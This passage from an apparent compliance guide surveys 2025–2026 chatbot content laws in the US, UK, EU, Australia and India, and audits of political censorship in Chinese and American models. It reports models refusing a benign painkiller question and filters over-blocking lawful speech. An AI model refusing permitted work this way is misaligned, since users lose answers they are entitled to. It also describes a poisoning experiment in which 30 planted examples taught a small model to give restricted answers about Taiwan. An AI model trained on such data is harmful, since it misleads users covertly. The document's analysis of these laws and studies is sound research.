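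They also define "companion" differently. Most cover only chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over time. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. The example app, which answers questions about painkillers, could therefore count as a companion in Iowa even without a personality.

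### SB 243 in its own words

California's definition lies in between. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Because the bot only has to be "capable" of this, a general assistant that remembers earlier conversations may qualify even if nobody markets it as a friend. The main exemption is for bots used only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. China's companion rules leave out knowledge questions, so an app could fall outside them and still count as a companion chatbot in California.

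An operator covered by SB 243 must do the following for all users:

- tell them that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled;
- maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and publish its details;
- refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

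The painkiller question doesn't plainly trigger the referral, because asking which drugs are dangerous together expresses no intention. If the user's next message did express one, the referral would be required.

An operator that *knows* a user is a minor has extra duties. It must disclose the AI in every case, give the three-hourly reminder to take a break, and take reasonable measures against producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct or statements that directly tell the minor to engage in it. The clause on sexual output does not seem to cover an erotic story in text, though other laws may. Because the extra duties depend on knowing that a user is a minor, operators have little reason to find out how old their users are. Most of the other states extend the duty to operators who have reason to know, and Tobey and colleagues single out Colorado and Georgia for requiring commercially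 reasonable methods of estimating age.

SB 243 does not mention filters. A trained model and a written protocol might satisfy the duties for now, but from 1 July 2027 the operator must report each year how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year. Counting them requires software outside the model that recognises and logs each referral. The operator must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the act does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a guard model with a good test score would qualify.

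Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. In September 2026, California added a requirement that chatbot developers conduct and publish annual assessments of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

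### Connecticut, Colorado and New York

Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, and the chatbot provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They prohibit providing an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain interactions, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). These include encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, and offering mental health services (with narrow exceptions). They also include any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*.

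Read literally, this is close to a ban on general chatbots for teenagers, because nearly any capable language model can write a romantic scene if a user pushes hard enough, and it is foreseeable that some will. A more forgiving reading would judge the finished product, including its filters, by what an ordinary minor could foreseeably get from it, so a good moderation layer would count. The wording fits both readings. Until a court rules, an operator has to choose between following the first, which is expensive, and relying on the second, which is risky. Violations of the law's general companion duties, which the state's attorney general enforces, can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models*.

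The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut's crisis protocol requirement calls for "evidence-based methods" of detection and "clinical best practices" in responding, but defines neither term. An operator therefore cannot know in advance which detection tool is good enough.

Colorado may settle some of these questions by regulation. Its attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026, which Tobey and colleagues think may shape enforcement. The law restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, including health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. For the example app, this restriction would apply to the system prompt as much as to filtering, since an instruction to act as an experienced pharmacist could lead the chatbot to violate it.

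New York has gone furthest in listing prohibited chatbot behaviour. Its older companion law had no additional duties for minors, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 that defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and prohibits them for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). These include pretending to be human, building emotional dependency, encouraging self-harm and having sexually explicit conversations. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000, and violations can also lead to the chatbot being shut down and data being destroyed.

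The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine weeks after the signing. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, providers must offer several methods of age assurance, including one that does not rely on government identification, and must delete the age data after the check. A filter could catch sexually explicit messages, but emotional dependency will be as hard for New York's operators to detect as it is for China's.

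Operators outside these definitions can still be sued under other laws. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Congress has done little by comparison, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It does not require a chatbot to screen what it generates in a private conversation.

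### Topics, harms and free speech

Laws like these restrict what a product may output, so in the United States they are open to challenge under the First Amendment. When a law restricts speech because of its subject, courts generally require the state to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is closely tailored to that reason. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had studies showing a correlation between the games and aggression, but the Court required proof that the games caused harm.

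The objection applies most strongly to rules about topics. "Self-harm content" can mean encouragement to self-harm, but it can also mean a recovery story, a novel, or a frightened teenager asking what to do about a friend. An operator facing fines will set its filter to catch all of these, because the law punishes missed violations and usually does not punish over-blocking. The people with the most reason to talk about the subject then lose the most lawful speech. Requiring risk assessments instead of banning content does not avoid the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make companies assess and mitigate the risk of children seeing harmful material online, because that made them judge lawful speech on the state's behalf. The ruling is an obvious precedent for opponents of the state's new audit law. The California Senate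 Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*, an analysis of an early draft of that bill, noted that courts had enjoined two related laws.

The first of two replies is that chatbot output may not be speech in the relevant sense. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit against the companion service Character.AI declined to treat its output as protected speech. That was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, so it is weak support for this argument.

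The better reply is to base the rule on a demonstrable harm. A realistic nude picture of a classmate injures that person whether or not anyone finds nudity offensive. The EU made this argument in the text of its ban, which it called a justified interference with free expression because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who did not consent to them. The American position is more complicated, even for rules based on harm. The Supreme Court allows bans on sexual images of real children because making them abuses the child, but in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it struck down a ban on virtual images that involved no real child and were not obscene.

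The crisis referral in SB 243 looks fairly safe under this test because it adds a helpful message without suppressing anything. Connecticut's list looks more vulnerable to challenge because it would deny a seventeen-year-old an entire product over a romantic scene the product might write. States have more room to keep sexual material from minors than violent material, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornographic sites. But Connecticut's category of "romantic" interaction is much broader than the material the Texas law covers.

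### The United Kingdom's gap

Britain's Online Safety Act dates from 2023, and Parliament wrote it mainly with social networks and search engines in mind. Whether it covers a chatbot depends on how the product works. The regulator, Ofcom (2026), explained in February that the Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if three things are true:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
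- the chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases to answer;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Turning on web search can therefore make the example app count as a search service, with duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. If search is off and the app has no sharing or pornography, it may have no duties under the Act, even with the same model and users. If someone posts a picture made by a chatbot on a social network, the network must treat it like any other user content.

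In March 2026 the House of Lords approved a much harsher remedy, amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes. The House of Commons rejected the amendments in April. The government preferred to extend the existing regime, and the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers extend it to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content.

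They have not yet used it. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them. It runs until 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow that year (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*). The proposals extend to image, video and audio generators, and to tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers covered by the rules would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service produces illegal content. Fines could reach £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. This is a process duty, so it would not specifically require a filter, but an operator without one would need to explain how it reduces the risk by other means.

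The Crime and Policing Act also creates offences aimed at the tools themselves. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) lists these as making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a tool for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. The offences apply to both companies and individuals. They cover tools made or adapted for that use, a description that fits an undressing app much better than a general image generator with an imperfect filter. Separately, since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone to create one, so the user who types the request may also be committing a crime.

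### The European Union's ban on undressing tools

The EU regulates AI output mainly through two laws. The Digital Services Act covers platforms and requires the largest to identify, analyse and mitigate the risks their services create. The AI Act regulates AI systems as products. In July 2026 the EU amended it to ban "nudification" (using AI to make sexual or nude images of real people without their consent) and AI-made child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

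The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines the intimate material narrowly. It must be realistic and show an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity, and the person must not have given explicit consent. The ban covers audio and video as well as pictures, but it does not cover cartoons or a change of background in an existing nude photo.

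A provider breaks the law by marketing a system *intended* to make such material. For a general image generator the test has more steps. The provider is in breach if both of these hold:

- the system's design or capabilities make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

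A business that merely uses someone else's system breaks the law only if it does so *for the purpose* of making such material. This narrower rule would not usually apply to the operator of the example app. It would normally be a provider because it offers a product to the public under its own name, even though it downloaded the model.

The examples of safeguards in the regulation's preamble include data cleaning and refusal training, which change the model, and prompt guardrails, content classification, filtering and abuse detection, which are layers around it. The preamble also lists limits on use and a way for people to report abuse. None of these is compulsory by itself. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

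The text doesn't rule out relying on refusal training alone, but the standard is hard to meet that way. If competitors use filters as well, filters are part of the state of the art. A provider also has to correct reported misuse, which is much faster with a filter than by retraining. For models with public weights, the preamble says that corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the developer released the system. That may help the developer, who can't recall the weights. It is less help to an operator running the model on its own servers, who could add a filter the same day.

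An image classifier can detect that a picture shows a naked adult, but even a more accurate one can't determine whether that person agreed to it. A general-purpose operator will probably block realistic nudity whenever a user uploads a photo of a person, which will also block some lawful requests. To allow those requests, a service needs a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent.

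Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). The Commission's guidelines are still in draft, with a consultation open until 8 January 2027. Early compliance looks poor, since nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A day or two is too short to judge the law, but this suggests that sites built for this purpose had not prepared to comply. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

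Article 50 of the AI Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Marking does not block content, but the operator has to build it into the output path and cannot rely on safety training instead.

### The Grok inquiries

The first large test of these European and British rules involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. Some of these people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so it is a rough estimate.

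Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X said it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open. The European Commission opened an inquiry on 26 January. On 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, began examining whether X and xAI had processed personal data lawfully and built in enough safeguards.

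Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risk of the images spreading on its network, and whether it took them down quickly. It is also examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). Because of the gap in the Act, Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, even though the same model could make the same images in the product attached to X, which Ofcom could investigate.

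The Commission's case has exposed a different weakness in process duties, which is that a company may be able to comply on paper by choosing what to assess. X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok. In the reports, X treated child protection mostly as a matter of age checks and rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave an integrated chatbot out of their reports.

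Neither inquiry has published a finding that other operators could use to judge how good a filter must be. The Commission's inquiry was still open on 3 December 2026, and Ofcom was still issuing updates on its investigation in mid-October. X changed the product within days of the British investigation opening, so the publicity or the threat of a penalty may have had more effect so far than any decision. But the fix was incomplete or did not last. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform.

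Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not finished enforcing the old rules. This is persuasive for child abuse material, which was already illegal. But the nudification ban also covers small apps with no social network attached, while the risk duties apply only to very large services.

### Australia and India

Australia regulates through industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registers and can enforce under the Online Safety Act 2021. Codes in force since 9 March 2026 cover AI companions and other chatbots that can produce sexual content, or content that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. Services must keep this material from children, and the riskier ones must check users' ages before giving access. An industry standard from December 2024 covers child sexual abuse and pro-terror material and extends to high-impact image and text generators. Breaches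 can cost up to A$49.5 million. Safety training may lower a service's risk, but it can't establish a user's age.

India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. They define "synthetically generated information" as artificial or altered audio, images and video that look real, so a text answer about painkillers isn't covered. A service that lets people create such material must use technical measures to prevent unlawful kinds, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent, false documents and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Lawful synthetic media must carry a visible or audible label and permanent metadata that helps trace its origin. Intermediaries also have three hours, down from 36, to act on a government or court order to remove content.

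The Indian rules come closest to requiring a moderation layer outright. They specify technical measures as well as the content those measures must stop, and a developer can't train a model to attach permanent metadata to its files. A three-hour deadline also means that someone with authority to remove content has to be on duty at night.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who is bound | Content | Form of duty | In force? |
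|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion-chatbot operators | Suicide and self-harm; some sexual output to minors | Process, with named measures | Yes; annual reports from July 2027 |
| New York, October 2026 law | Companion-chatbot providers | Twelve unsafe features with under-18s | Result, plus age checks | From 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Providers of conversational AI | Self-harm, sexual or romantic interaction and other harms to minors | Capability ban, plus a crisis protocol | From 1 January 2027 |
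| Colorado companion law | Providers of conversational AI | Crisis messages; harm to minors; false professional claims | Process, with named measures | 2027; detailed rules proposed |
| UK Online Safety Act | User-to-user, search and pornography services | Illegal content; content harmful to children | Process | Yes, but not for all standalone chatbots |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Makers, holders and suppliers of image generators | Child abuse images; fake intimate images | Ban on purpose-built tools | Enacted April 2026 |
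| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms, for risk duties | Illegal content and other systemic risks | Process | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Providers; users with a forbidden purpose | Intimate images without consent; child abuse material | Capability ban, with a defence for adequate safeguards | Since 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative systems | All synthetic content | Named measure (marking) | Yes; older systems since 2 December 2026 |
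| Australian industry codes | Online services, including AI companions | Sexual, self-harm and similar content for minors | Process, with age checks | Since 9 March 2026 |
| India's 2026 amendment | Intermediaries that create or host synthetic media | Unlawful synthetic audio and images; labels on the rest | Named measures and result | Since 20 February 2026 |

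## Compare the local content standard with what the model already does

SB 243 and the Interim Measures specify what an operator must prevent, but their wording is broad and open to interpretation. The people who label examples for a filter or read flagged conversations need more exact definitions, so the operator first turns each law into entries that two reviewers would apply in the same way. It can then test the model against those entries to see how far safety training already meets them.

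### Write entries that two reviewers would apply alike

A usable entry has a category, a definition, a list of similar content that the operator permits, some examples and an action. The two draft entries below are for the example app. One is based on the Chinese list of 31 risks and the other on California's companion-chatbot law.

| Part | China: separatism | California: self-harm |
|---|---|---|
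| Category | Incitement of separatism | Suicide and self-harm content |
| Definition | Text that urges people to split territory from the state | Text that encourages suicide or self-harm, or explains a method |
| Permitted neighbours | The region's geography, customs and history | Prevention advice, recovery stories, questions from a worried friend |
| Breaks the rule | A leaflet calling on a province to secede | A character tells the user that dying would end the pain |
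| Keeps to the rule | A summary of the province's history for a school essay | A list of painkillers that are dangerous together |
| Action | Withhold the answer, log it, correct the model and report | Withhold the answer; give a crisis line if the user has expressed suicidal thoughts |

The Californian definition is narrower than the statute, which does not say whether a recovery story counts as self-harm content. Narrowing the definition is a legal judgement, so a lawyer should approve the wording and the operator should record the reasons.

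Permitted topics close to forbidden ones are easy to leave out because the law seldom lists them. The Chinese standard is an exception. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's English translation of the standard, the questions a model must not refuse should cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. These subjects are the closest to the forbidden political content, so an operator that blocks them all would fail this part of the assessment. The standard also requires a written basis for judging each of the 31 risks. When people label training data, one person must apply the labels and another must review them.

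An operator drafting a local content standard can follow the example of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the kinds of user who might ask for hazardous content, sorts the requests into categories, and gives guidelines for calling a response "violating" or "non-violating". *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains that, for an earlier version, the drafters spent ten weeks on the categories and refined the definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts. An operator can likewise write examples and revise each definition until the person who wrote an example can say whether it breaks the rule.

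A trial with two reviewers shows whether other people can apply it. Suppose they label the same 100 messages separately and agree on 90. If each of them flagged ten messages, they agreed on only five of those. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, exposes the problem. Two people who each flagged 10% of messages at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so

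kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44,

where 1 is perfect agreement. The ten messages on which the reviewers disagreed show where the definition needs rewriting.

### Compare the 31 risks with an industry list

An operator could take its categories from a public list, such as the 12 hazards in *AILuminate*, the MLCommons benchmark, which other developers have adopted. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a safety classifier that uses the same list, and argues that verdicts based on home-made categories can't be compared across systems. That argument is sound for general safety, but the list covers only part of what Chinese law requires.

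| Subject | Chinese list | MLCommons list |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property, privacy, defamation | Named | Named |
| Sexual content | Obscenity and pornography | Sexual content |
| Violence and terrorism | Promotion of either | Violent crimes |
| Hatred and discrimination | Ethnic hatred and nine kinds of discrimination | Hate |
| Suicide and self-harm | Part of harm to physical or mental health | Named |
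| Bad advice | Wrong or useless content in sensitive services such as medicine and finance | Specialised advice on health, finance, law and elections |
| Child sexual exploitation, other sex crimes, indiscriminate weapons, non-violent crimes | No separate entries; an open category covers other illegal content | Four separate hazards |
| Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image | Named | Absent |
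| False and harmful information | Named | No general category |
| Unfair competition, business ethics | Named | No separate entry |

The lists differ because they serve different purposes. AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, a guide to the earlier version, explains that the categories focus on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions. Calling for a province to secede is lawful in many countries, so it doesn't belong on such a list. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a "common-denominator approach" that treats all places the same way.

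MLCommons now offers its safety tests in Chinese as well as English and French. A model that scores well on the Chinese test handles those 12 hazards in Chinese, but it may still fail the Chinese standard, which also covers subversion. A guard model trained only on the 12 hazards may fail the standard too, because it has no label for subversion.

The benchmark also evaluates one question and one answer at a time. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives this as the reason for leaving out bias, which needs a longer context to assess. For the same reason, the benchmark can't test for emotional dependence on an AI companion, which both China and New York regulate.

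The practical approach is to label each example with the narrowest legal category and keep a separate table that maps those categories to the industry list. The classifier's developers merged the 12 hazards into seven categories so that each had enough training examples, and they admit that the mapping loses information. An operator can merge narrow labels at any time, but to split a broad one it has to reread every example.

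### Sort each entry by what the model does

Once the standard is written, the operator switches off all filters and sends the model requests for each entry. The operator then sorts the results by whether the standard forbids the content and whether the model produces it.

Suppose the example app's model comes from a developer outside China. The model writes the secession leaflet and refuses to encourage self-harm. It also refuses the painkiller question, apparently because the wording resembles a request for help with an overdose. Neither Chinese nor Californian law forbids a factual answer to that question, so the decision is up to the operator, whose policy allows one.

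| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard forbids** | Encouragement to self-harm (China and California) | Secession leaflet (China) |
| **Standard allows** | Painkiller question (China and California) | Secession leaflet (California) |

Two of the cells require changes. The leaflet in China needs a new restriction, either in the moderation layer or in the model. For the painkiller question, the operator has to get an answer from a model that withholds one, perhaps by rewriting the system prompt, training the model further or choosing another. An extra filter would not help, because it can't supply a missing answer. In China, withholding this answer is also a compliance problem, because the standard tests for over-blocking.

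The leaflet appears twice because China and California have different rules. Training the model to refuse it would fix the Chinese product but make the Californian one refuse unnecessarily.

A model's response to the same request can vary, so each placement in the table depends on how often the model answers or refuses. If the model writes the leaflet in 5 of 100 attempts, the operator should still treat it as a model that answers. The Chinese standard allows up to 10% of sampled raw output to fail, so that rate is within its limit, but the Interim Measures still prohibit each leaflet that reaches a user. If the model refuses the painkiller question in 5 of 100 attempts, the operator might reasonably accept that. The table also leaves out anything the law requires a product to add, such as a crisis referral, and these additions need a separate test.

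Evasive answers are harder to classify. A model may politely give a false answer, or recite a government's position instead of answering. The operator has to decide beforehand how to count such replies, and this choice can completely change the result, as the research on Chinese models shows.

### Chinese and American models on Chinese politics

The developer's country is a useful first guess at how a model already handles political entries. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations and counted short replies containing phrases such as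 "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals.

| Model | Version | Refusals to Chinese-language questions |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% |
| Two Llama 2 models and three GPT models (US) | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

The models differed in accuracy as well as in how often they refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses missed every key part of the correct answer, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. An operator that wanted a factual answer about him would have to do more than remove a refusal.

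The restrictions also affected subjects that nobody would put in a content standard. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have caused the refusal. The models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current versions, but the gap between the two groups is too large to attribute to chance.

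### What the DeepSeek audits found

Pan and Xu could not tell whether the model itself refused or a filter in the developer's service blocked the answer. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other researchers could test the model without that service. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 restricted political answers even when it ran privately from the downloaded weights. Anyone who builds on those weights therefore inherits the restrictions.

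The researchers collected questions on subjects that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. Most came from Twitter and Reddit, and GPT-4o wrote some. They discarded every question that any of three comparison models treated as unsafe, then kept the ones that R1 refused or answered with a stock passage praising Chinese policy, about 10,030 questions. Stock passages made up 97.3% of these responses and refusals 2.7%, so a test that looked for apologies would have missed nearly all of them.

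R1's restriction rate on this collection is 100% by design. A new set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive topics, gives a fairer measure. R1 restricted more than 90% of the questions on 86 of the topics.

The discarding step is worth copying. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also restricted about 83% of the 1,156 prompts in an existing collection about the Chinese Communist Party, because many asked for something harmful. An operator that used those prompts to measure political restrictions would mostly measure ordinary safety training.

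Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara got a much lower figure for the same model in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 censored topics. Twelve requests (1.9%) produced an error or a blank. In another 72 cases (11.1%), R1's visible reasoning included the topic's key words but its final answer contained none of them. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics had either problem.

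The three studies of DeepSeek measured different things:

| Study | Questions | What counted as a restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 145 on Chinese politics | Short replies with refusal phrases | about 36% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 646 censored topics | Errors, blanks, or answers with none of the topic's key words | 13% |
| Naseh and colleagues | 2,880 on 96 sensitive topics | Refusals and stock official passages | Over 90% on 86 topics |

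An answer that names Taiwan and then recites the official position would pass the test that Qiu and colleagues used and fail the one in *R1dacted*. The questions differed too, and a general request to comment on a social issue is easier to answer safely than a pointed question. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 itself, so Qiu and colleagues are mistaken in suggesting that the results differ because the earlier team tested "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues also tried six distilled models, and each restricted at most 0.3% of the prompts.

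The gap between R1's reasoning and its answers matters to an operator that wants to display or log the reasoning, which may contain forbidden content that the answer omits. But the method can't show why the answer omits it. A filter in DeepSeek's service might have removed it, or the model might have learned to write safer final answers. Counting key words is also a rough test, because a relevant answer may use other words.

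### How language and place change the answers

The example app serves China and California, so its users will write in at least two languages. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 restricted 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. An operator that tests only in English cannot assume the same refusals will appear in other languages.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, testing 15 models from 2023 to 2025 on 1,118 sensitive statements in 13 languages. They ran some models locally and reached the others through connections in up to 12 countries, collecting over 700,000 replies. They counted outright refusals and "soft moderation", which includes evasion, heavy disclaimers and false information. The combined rate was 34% for statements in Zulu, 28% in German and 22% in Portuguese. The researchers suspect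 that the models were trained on too little Zulu to assess it well, but they did not test this.

Moderation also varied with where the request came from. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over half of a set of statements about German politics when the request came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and about 29% when it came from Brazil. This comparison is more reliable than the study's national averages, which cover different sets of models because some companies did not serve every country. Russia had the highest average, but the only online models available there were DeepSeek, Claude and Grok, and Claude had the highest moderation rate of any model in the study. When the researchers added a location to the prompt of a downloaded model, Qwen 2.5, they found no significant change. The example operator runs its own weights, so it should pay more attention to its users' languages than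 to their locations.

None of these rates can be used directly in the two-by-two table. Lipphardt and colleagues count a reply as softly moderated if the model disagrees with a hateful statement. In one case, Gemini rejected the claim that gay people are a burden on society and explained why, which most operators would call a good answer. The researchers also sent each request only once, and software classified nearly all the replies.

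American models can answer the same question differently depending on which Chinese script it is written in. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) gave seven of these models identically worded requests for information in Simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, but described camps, surveillance and genocide when asked in Traditional characters.

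The prompt topics included 582 censored keywords, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, with 491 ordinary nouns as a control. The researchers repeated each prompt ten times between November 2024 and January 2025. They compared refusals, how opinionated the answers were, the associations between words, and how closely the answers resembled censored text. For the last measure, they trained a classifier on Baidu's online encyclopedia, which follows Chinese censorship rules, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which does not. The classifier was correct on 91% of a separate set of news articles.

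Every model differed between the scripts on at least one measure, but not always in the expected direction. Across all seven models, prompts in Traditional characters drew more refusals (9,835) than those in Simplified (7,850). Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, which makes their hypothesis easier to support. Some measures also differed for the ordinary nouns, where censorship should have had no effect. The differences in opinion and content are more convincing evidence of bias than the refusal counts.

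### Deliberate training or censored text

A developer may train a model to avoid a subject. The model may also have seen little about the subject because censors had already removed material from its training text. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages used to train many models, for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, and found text from 325 of them.

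The remedy for a refusal depends on its cause. If a model learned the facts but also learned to withhold them, further training might get it to state them. If it never learned the facts, removing the refusal could produce an invented answer, and the operator would have to supply the information through search or documents.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the two causes in several ways, including by comparing responses in Chinese and English. Censored text should have a greater effect in Chinese, and the models did refuse more often in Chinese. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, which suggests that the text is not the whole explanation. The test is imperfect because a model can apply what it learned in one language to another.

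The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions among the 145, which makes general technical weakness an unlikely cause. The smaller gap is weaker evidence against censored training text as the cause. Censors remove the most material on the most sensitive subjects, so censored text and regulation would both produce this pattern. The low refusal rate of ChatGLM, whose tested version predates the Interim Measures, fits a regulatory explanation, but that is one model, and its academic origins may also have made it more open. Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

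The developers of the American models in the study of Chinese scripts had no obvious reason to teach them Beijing's position, so censored training text is a plausible cause of the differences between the two scripts. Other plausible causes are cultural differences between the places that use each script and the amount of training text in each. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the models were trained on.

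The best evidence of deliberate training is the form of R1's answers. R1 normally reasons at length before it replies, but on the restricted questions it skipped the reasoning and went straight to a stock passage. Gaps in the training text might explain missing knowledge, but they probably wouldn't explain the skipped reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, restricted only 13% of the same prompts. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the prompts based on how R1 reacted to them, but this drop is very large.

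An experiment by Naseh and colleagues also shows that such behaviour takes little training. They added 30 restricted answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on the combined set. The model then gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores changed little. The restrictions also spread to other sensitive topics. The experiment shows that a developer could produce R1's behaviour this way, but not that DeepSeek did.

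### Harms that outsiders miss

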